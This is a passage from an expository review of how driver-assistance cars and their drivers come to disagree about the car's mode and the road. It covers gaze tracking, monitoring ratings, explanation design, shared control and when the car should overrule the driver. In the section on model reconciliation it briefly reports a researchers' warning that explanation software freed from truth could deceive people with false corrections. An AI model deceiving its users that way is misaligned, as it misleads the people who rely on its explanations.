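Drivers hardly touch the controls while automation is working, so much recent research tracks their gaze. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people in a simulator shifted their gaze to a tablet significantly less during manual driving than during automated driving or transitions between the two. If the automation is off but a driver looks around as people do during automated driving, that is some evidence of mode confusion.

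To detect conflicts about what is on the road, the car needs to identify which object the driver has looked at. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a system with one camera facing the driver and another facing the road. The system estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, maps it onto the road image and selects the object that best matches. The car could then check whether the driver had looked at a motorcycle it had detected. It still couldn't determine whether the driver had noticed the motorcycle, or what the driver expected the car to do about it.

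*Visuomotor coordination on the road* reports that people's gaze kept following the direction of the car even when they weren't steering. A driver whose gaze stops doing this may have stopped monitoring the car's path. The signal was clearest in short periods around critical events. The researchers warn against using it alone, because a restrictive stretch of road can change people's behaviour in a similar way. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025) notes that traffic and the use of adaptive cruise control may also affect the gaze measures used to detect distraction.

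These studies measure where people look, but a car would still have to infer what they believe from that. *Detection and Correction of Driver Mode Confusion Using LLM-Based Semantic Feedback* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses mode confusion at Level 2 directly and uses a language model to give the driver feedback.

### Driver monitoring measures attention

Monitoring systems in today's cars mostly measure whether the driver is paying attention. Research on driver state has similar aims. For example, *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals* lists attention, drowsiness, fatigue and distraction among its targets.

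Inattention and false belief can occur separately. A driver who knowingly texts at Level 2 is inattentive but understands the mode. A camera could detect that driver's inattention. However, it would have rated most of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track as attentive, even though they wrongly expected the car to act. When a driver has both problems, a reminder may bring their eyes back to the road without correcting the false belief.

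Independent tests have found large differences in how well cars detect inattention. Researchers from AAA, the American motoring organisation, drove four cars on a 24-mile stretch of toll road in southern California, with a second vehicle ahead as a safety lookout (*Driver Monitoring Fact Sheet*, 2022). Two of the cars monitored the driver with cameras and two relied on steering-wheel input. In ten-minute runs, the drivers took their hands off the wheel and looked down, looked towards the centre console, or tried to fool the system.

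AAA's *Face It* reports that the cameras alerted drivers 50 seconds sooner than the steering-wheel systems when the drivers were looking down, and 51 seconds sooner when they were looking at the console. The steering-wheel systems allowed up to 5.65 minutes of continuous distraction, long enough to travel more than six miles at 65 mph. Drivers needed to move the wheel only slightly to prevent an alert.

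The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has rated 14 partial automation systems under rules from March 2024. To earn a good overall rating, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position, among other requirements. The table counts the ratings in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*.

| Part of the rating | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
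|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Cooperative steering | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Overall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

These results may understate what newer cars can do. The rated cars were from model years 2021 to 2024, and IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* notes that the two Tesla systems used software from before the December 2023 recall. Even a perfect score would show only that a system notices when a driver has stopped paying attention, not when a driver is mistaken about which mode the system is in.

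Driver monitoring may also be off when a driver most needs it. IIHS reports that US drivers usually cannot turn on camera monitoring outside partial automation. If the monitoring stops when the automated steering disengages, the car is no longer monitoring the driver just when the driver may wrongly think it is still steering.

More sensitive cameras can also raise more false alarms. *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision* describes a system that detected all 27 participants looking left, right, up and down, but recognised normal forward looking in only 20 of them. If the system sounded an alert whenever it did not recognise forward looking, and drivers looked ahead in 90% of checks, about 70% of its alerts would be false.

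### When the machine's model is wrong

A car's record of its own mode is usually reliable, so if the driver's behaviour doesn't fit the mode, the driver is probably mistaken. The car's model of the road is less reliable. Reddy and colleagues' method assumes that the software's model of the physics is correct. If a car's software made the same assumption about its model of the road, it would treat a driver's correct response to something the car had missed as a sign that the driver was mistaken.

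*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator study in which, in every automated drive, the car followed a path that would hit a motorcycle from the side unless the driver intervened. The car gave no warning, as in a silent failure at Level 2. Drivers who steered away were right to override the automation. The researchers had told participants that the system might detect objects wrongly and that they should step in, so these drivers had more reason to doubt the car than most owners do.

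*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) considers the same problem in robots that help people at home, where the robot and the user disagree about the state of the world. It draws on the psychological concept of a first-order false belief, which involves understanding that another person can be wrong about a fact. A machine also needs to allow for the possibility that it is wrong itself.

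The next table shows how much this matters when a car has detected nothing in its lane and the driver suddenly swerves. The figures are invented, and for simplicity the example assumes that only one explanation can be true.

| Explanation | Probability before the swerve | Chance of a swerve if true | Probability after the swerve | If the software rules out its own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car has missed an obstacle | 1% | 50% | 77% | 0% |
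| The driver has a false belief | 1% | 5% | 8% | 34% |
| Neither | 98% | 0.1% | 15% | 66% |

If the software considers all three explanations, the swerve is strong evidence that the car has missed something. Software that rules out its own error can't interpret it that way, however hard the driver steers. It treats the swerve as the driver's mistake or as meaningless, and discards what may be the only sign of a silent failure.

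Other observations help distinguish between the explanations. If the driver was looking at one spot on the road and steered away from it, they probably saw something there. If they were reaching for the back seat when the wheel moved, the movement was probably an accident, like many of the steering overrides in NHTSA's investigation. The car can also search its camera image again, in the area the driver steered away from, with a lower threshold for detecting objects.

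The design of the steering affects how much of this evidence a car receives. A driver who hesitates to touch the wheel, because the automation resists or switches off, will correct the car less often. In its cooperative steering rating, IIHS checks whether lane centring discourages the driver from steering. It rated General Motors' Super Cruise and both Tesla systems poor.

The car also gets no information from a disagreement that the driver doesn't act on. A driver who sees a bag in the lane and trusts the car to avoid it does nothing, just like a driver on an empty road. The driver's inaction is therefore only weak evidence that the software's model of the road is right, especially after the car has gone a long time without a mistake.

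## Correcting the conflict, and deciding which side should give way

Once a car's software has evidence that the car and its driver disagree, the conflict has to be resolved. A designer can correct the driver's beliefs with displays, explanations and training, or make the car behave as drivers already expect. If neither works in time, the design has to determine whether the driver or the car prevails.

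### Showing the driver what the car is doing

*How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) sets out six aims for everything through which a car and its driver communicate, including the pedals and the car's motion. The driver should understand what the automation can do and what it is doing, trust it as much as it deserves, maintain the right level of attention, rarely be surprised, feel comfortable and find the car easy to use.

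Cars on sale at the time fell short of the first aim. In the Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class, a steering-wheel symbol changed from green to grey when the steering assistance was on but not working properly. A Level 2 driver who was watching the road, as they should, would notice this only by chance. Carsten and Martens want a sound whenever the automation switches off, and a different look for the whole display when the driver's duty changes from steering to supervising. They also suggest letting the car's lane keeping get noticeably worse when its sensors are unreliable. A driver could feel this without looking at the dashboard, but the car would drive worse just when it was already in difficulty.

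A symbol can show whether a function is on, but not how close it is to its limits. Continuous feedback can show both. Seppelt and Lee call this "dynamic feedback" in the title of their paper *Keeping the driver in the loop*, cited in *A Design Space for Human Sensor and Actuator Focused In-Vehicle Interaction* (2022).

Suppose a car's cruise control can brake at up to 3 m/s², and the car is closing on a lorry at 30 km/h. To avoid hitting the lorry, it must brake at 0.6 m/s² if the gap is 60 metres, 1.7 m/s² at 20 metres and 3.5 m/s² at 10 metres. A gauge showing the braking needed as a share of the limit would climb from 19% to 58% and then 116%, so the driver could step in before it reached 100%. The crew of the China Airlines 747 had no such gauge for their autopilot's growing corrections.

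The gauge covers only what the car has detected. It would have stayed at zero for the rubbish bag on Volvo's test track. Tesla's picture of the surrounding traffic has a similar weakness, because drivers can discover a missed vehicle only by looking away from the road and noticing that it isn't in the picture. Carsten and Martens think this display is better at building trust than at preparing drivers to intervene.

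### Explaining after the takeover

An explanation that comes with a takeover request uses up time the driver needs. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, avoided this by having the car explain after the driver had switched the automation back on. In a simulator, 45 people aged 22 to 28 used a Level 3 car that couldn't handle bends with a radius under 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres. Everyone read about both limits in a manual first.

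The car asked the driver to take over ten seconds before it reached a limit, and each group of 15 drivers heard different messages. One group heard only "Take over!" Another also heard the cause, such as "Thick fog, take over!" The third heard the cause and, five seconds after switching the automation back on, a ten-second explanation that included the exact limit. The drivers met 13 situations, eight of which led to a request. Many combined thin fog with a sharp bend or thick fog with a gentle one, so a driver could easily misjudge which condition had caused a request.

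In the 14th situation, the request failed and the automation switched off at a sharp bend without warning. A driver who did nothing hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later. Afterwards, participants took a 13-point test on when the car could drive itself.

| What the group heard | Median test score | Took over before the automation switched off | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 9 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
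| Request and cause | 12 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Request, cause and later explanation | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Crash rates differed significantly across the three groups, but the separate effect of the explanation is less certain. If the explanation had no effect, a gap as large as six crashes versus one would still occur about 8% of the time.

The conditions also favoured learning. Participants had nothing to do but watch the road, where signs showed the radius of each bend. A driver reading a phone would miss those signs. The failed request involved a limit the drivers had already met four times that day, and they had only two limits to learn, far fewer than for the BMW 740d's Level 3 mode.

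Earlier studies that Matsuo and colleagues review suggest that repetition matters. In one, user manuals didn't seem to help people decide correctly whether to take over. In another, teaching people the system's limits beforehand made their first takeover faster and more often successful, but people tend to forget such lessons after a few requests. This may help explain why a single training session did so little on Volvo's test track. Matsuo and colleagues' third group, by contrast, heard eight reminders of the limits.

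An explanation can also make people feel that they understand a system when they don't. In a study by Körber and others, explanations given 14 seconds after the request increased people's sense of understanding, but the researchers didn't check whether that understanding was correct. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes a more careful measure. Its 120 participants watched videos of three events in a self-driving car and rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief about each one. The researchers didn't ask about the correct belief because the explanation practically stated it, and people might have repeated it.

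### Finding the smallest useful explanation

A car and its driver may differ about dozens of facts, most of which don't matter to the decision in question. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, proposed a way to choose which facts to explain. In model reconciliation, the software looks for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model after which the machine's plan is the best one available. The condition is

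cost of the machine's plan in the corrected model = lowest cost of any plan in that model.

The search starts from the user's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets until a set meets the condition. Every correction must match the machine's model.

Suppose a car plans to leave the motorway at junction 4, but its driver expects to stay on until junction 6. The car has three facts that the driver lacks:

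- The motorway is closed after junction 5.
- A queue at junction 5 adds 11 minutes to the route that leaves there.
- A lower speed limit before junction 4 adds two minutes to every route.

The table shows the journey times, in minutes, that the driver would expect after learning some of these facts.

| What the driver learns | Leave at 6 | Leave at 5 | Leave at 4 | Best route for the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
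| Nothing | 20 | 24 | 28 | Junction 6 |
| The closure | – | 24 | 28 | Junction 5 |
| The queue | 20 | 35 | 28 | Junction 6 |
| The closure and the queue | – | 35 | 28 | Junction 4 |

The smallest sufficient explanation is "The motorway is closed after junction 5, and there's a long queue to leave there." If the car gave only the obvious reason, the closure, the driver would wonder why it didn't stay on until junction 5. The car needn't mention the speed limit, because it slows every route equally.

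A minimal explanation can stop working when the user learns more. In one of Chakraborti and colleagues' examples, a robot tucks in its arm before moving. The user may think this is unnecessary until they learn that the robot can move only with its arm tucked. If they later learn that the robot must also crouch to move, the plan seems to lack a step, because they don't know that tucking the arm also makes it crouch. So the researchers also define a longer explanation that stays valid no matter what other true facts the user learns.

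The search can be slow. With ten differences between the models, there are 1,024 possible sets of corrections, and one block-stacking problem took nearly two hours on the researchers' computer. The method also assumes that people can work out the best plan from the facts they have, and that the software knows what they believe. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* calls the second assumption unrealistic for robots that help people at home, and instead uses a language model to infer from the user's question how the two models differ. For example, a driver who asks "Why not junction 5?" has probably already heard about the closure.

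Another solution is to choose an explanation that works for several possible user models, an approach that *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) traces to work from 2018. If the car can't determine whether the driver has heard about the closure, it can mention both the closure and the queue, which adds a few unnecessary words.

Reconciliation normally moves the user's model towards the machine's, so it can pass the machine's mistakes on to the user. But an explanation also gives the user something to check. If the car's explanation is that the motorway is closed, and the driver can see traffic coming from the supposedly closed section, the driver has reason to doubt the car's map. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a dialogue in which the user corrects the machine. They also warn that if the software's own corrections no longer had to be true, it could deceive people with false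 ones.

### What people did with these explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method in two studies. In both, a robot searches a damaged building while its human commander has an out-of-date map. In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained its routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. The 12 who had to show that each route was correct and the best available usually marked every difference. Most of the ten who also had to use as little information as possible produced minimal explanations like the software's. Many participants added written comments, which suggests they didn't think map corrections were always enough.

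In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best one. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Most of those who asked for an explanation answered correctly. But whenever the explanation was complete, the route was the best one, so someone who trusted the robot without checking would also have done well. A few maps came with incomplete explanations that didn't settle the question, and most people judged those correctly too.

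The participants were mainly young adults looking at simple maps, and the software knew exactly which map they had. Drivers have less time, and software can only estimate what they believe. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people may also find some explanations more useful than others of the same length, so counting the facts in an explanation is only a rough guide to its usefulness.

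### Making the machine behave as people expect

A machine that does what its user expects has less to explain. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes scoring a plan by how far it is from the plans the user expects. A planner can then choose a less efficient plan that is closer to those expectations.

In the search-and-rescue study, the robot's lowest-cost routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Compromise routes averaged 8.5 and needed one correction, while routes that were already the best on the commander's map averaged 16 and needed none. These averages come from partly different maps, but they suggest that making the robot fully predictable can raise route cost substantially. People still asked for an explanation of the expected routes about a third of the time, perhaps because checking a route takes effort.

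The car on the motorway could compromise too. It could mention only the closure and leave at junction 5, as the driver would then expect, but the journey would take seven minutes longer. Explaining about the queue is clearly better, since it takes only a few seconds. When a car has two seconds to merge, it has no time to explain, and predictable behaviour matters more.

A designer can also prevent conflicts by giving the driver less to keep track of. Carsten and Martens recommend as few selectable modes as possible and standard symbols across brands. They also recommend using the car's map to let drivers switch on a function only where it works well, because people assume that a function they can switch on will work. Carmakers may be reluctant to do this because it makes the function available on fewer roads.

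Controls that look familiar should work the way users expect. In 2016, Fiat Chrysler recalled more than a million cars with an electronic gear selector that looked conventional but moved differently. Drivers thought they had put the car in park when they hadn't. A warning could have alerted them to the mistake, but a selector that worked like the ones they knew might have prevented it.

Carsten and Martens also criticise product names, including "Autopilot" and Volvo's description of a Level 2 car as "semi-autonomous". Like NHTSA, they report no experiment on the effect of a name. They don't think the SAE level would be a useful label either, because it doesn't show whether a car can change lanes or handle a roundabout. An accurate name, such as "supervised lane steering", would describe the function and the driver's part in it.

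### Taking turns or steering together

Another way to change the machine is to let the driver and the automation steer at the same time. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), two researchers debate whether to share control in this way or trade it, as in a takeover, and the third mediates. In the shared control they discuss, the driver can feel the automation's forces on the steering wheel.

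Abbink argues for sharing the steering as long as drivers remain responsible for catching errors. A driver who disagrees with the automation can push against it without switching it off, and the software can learn from the correction. Tesla's accidental steering overrides couldn't happen in the same way. Abbink cites a simulator study in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed on the road, while those who had handed it over drove off it.

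De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that keeping people involved preserves their errors. Shared control also improves routine driving only slightly. With shared control, drivers on a narrow road in one study averaged 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane, compared with 8.7 when they steered alone, and drove about 8 km/h faster. The forces can be too light to feel, so a driver may not know whether the system is on. If the system steers to overtake and the driver doesn't want to, they pull the wheel in opposite directions.

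De Winter's strongest evidence comes from *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020), a simulator experiment that compared three arrangements. In one, the software steered and ignored the driver's movements of the wheel. In the other two, the driver and the software steered together, with weak or strong guidance from the software. De Winter uses the results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the software steered correctly in 99% of them and into danger in the rest.

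| Who steers | Collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 10 |
| Both, strong guidance | 55 |
| Both, weak guidance | 228 |

The estimate leaves out times when the software swerves but there is no emergency. If each of these swerves caused a crash that a driver with strong guidance would have prevented, 45 of them for every 1,000 real emergencies would cancel the software's advantage over strong guidance. Ordinary driving situations vastly outnumber emergencies, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce that many.

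Petermeijer concludes that traded control suits simple roads, where the car can give plenty of notice or stop safely by itself, while shared control suits more complex roads, where nobody can predict exactly when the automation will fail. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but few studies have compared the two directly. Petermeijer also doubts that holding the wheel guarantees attention, and the Volvo results support that doubt.

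Abbink and de Winter disagree less than they seem to. Abbink accepts traded control once carmakers take responsibility for the automation. He treats emergency braking separately because it acts only when a driver is almost out of time. De Winter objects that this excludes one of the best examples of traded control.

### When the car should overrule the driver

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour of the Driver?*, considers what a car should do if a driver ignores its warning. The driver may be failing to do something necessary, such as braking, or doing something dangerous, such as changing lanes into another car. The car can use hard protection, where it acts and the driver can't override it, or soft protection, where it acts or resists but the driver can override it. Drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, although it prevents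 fewer of their errors.

Emergency braking is a good case for hard protection. The car may start to brake less than a second before a collision, when a crash is almost certain and the driver has no time to judge whether the car is right. Carsten and Martens argue that pressing the brake pedal, which cancels cruise control, shouldn't cancel emergency braking. The car should combine the driver's braking with its own, since both are meant to slow it down.

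Japanese regulators once worried that drivers would stop paying attention if cars could brake for them, so early systems only reduced the damage from a collision. Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on emergency braking this way, because they rarely see it work, gain no useful free time from it and would be risking their lives. European rules have since made automatic emergency braking mandatory.

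Lane changes are a better case for soft protection. A driver who crosses a line without signalling may be drifting, or may be avoiding something the car hasn't detected. If the car resists gently, it can alert a drifting driver and still let one who has seen a hazard complete the lane change. If it blocks the movement, it may prevent the only correct response to a silent failure.

*Shared lateral control with on-line adaptation of the automation degree* (2020) describes a controller that switches between these approaches. In a test, it prevented a lane change while the driver monitor classified the driver as distracted. Once the monitor classified the driver as alert, the controller reduced its assistance to a quarter, and the driver changed lanes easily. This would stop many dangerous drifts. But a driver who looks up from a phone and swerves around a pedestrian may still be classified as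 distracted, and the car would then resist the swerve with its strongest assistance, even though the driver was right.

A designer can compare the two kinds of protection by estimating how often the car will be wrong when it intervenes. Let w be that probability. Under soft protection, let u be the chance that a mistaken driver overrules the car, and v the chance that a driver who is right does so. If both kinds of error do equal harm, hard protection is better when

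w × v < (1 − w) × u, or equivalently w < u ÷ (u + v).

Suppose that, during lane changes, 10% of mistaken drivers (u) and 60% of correct ones (v) push through the resistance. Hard protection is better only if the car is wrong in fewer than about 14% of its interventions. In the last second before a crash, drivers have no time to overrule the car deliberately, so u and v are both small and roughly equal. This raises the threshold to about 50%, and emergency braking should be wrong far less often than that.

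However, the two errors seldom do equal harm, as the Austin school-bus case showed. If a car has stopped somewhere safe and the driver and the system disagree about whether to move, the car should usually wait, because it can still move a few seconds later. On a motorway, stopping can cause a crash, so braking should not be the default when they disagree.
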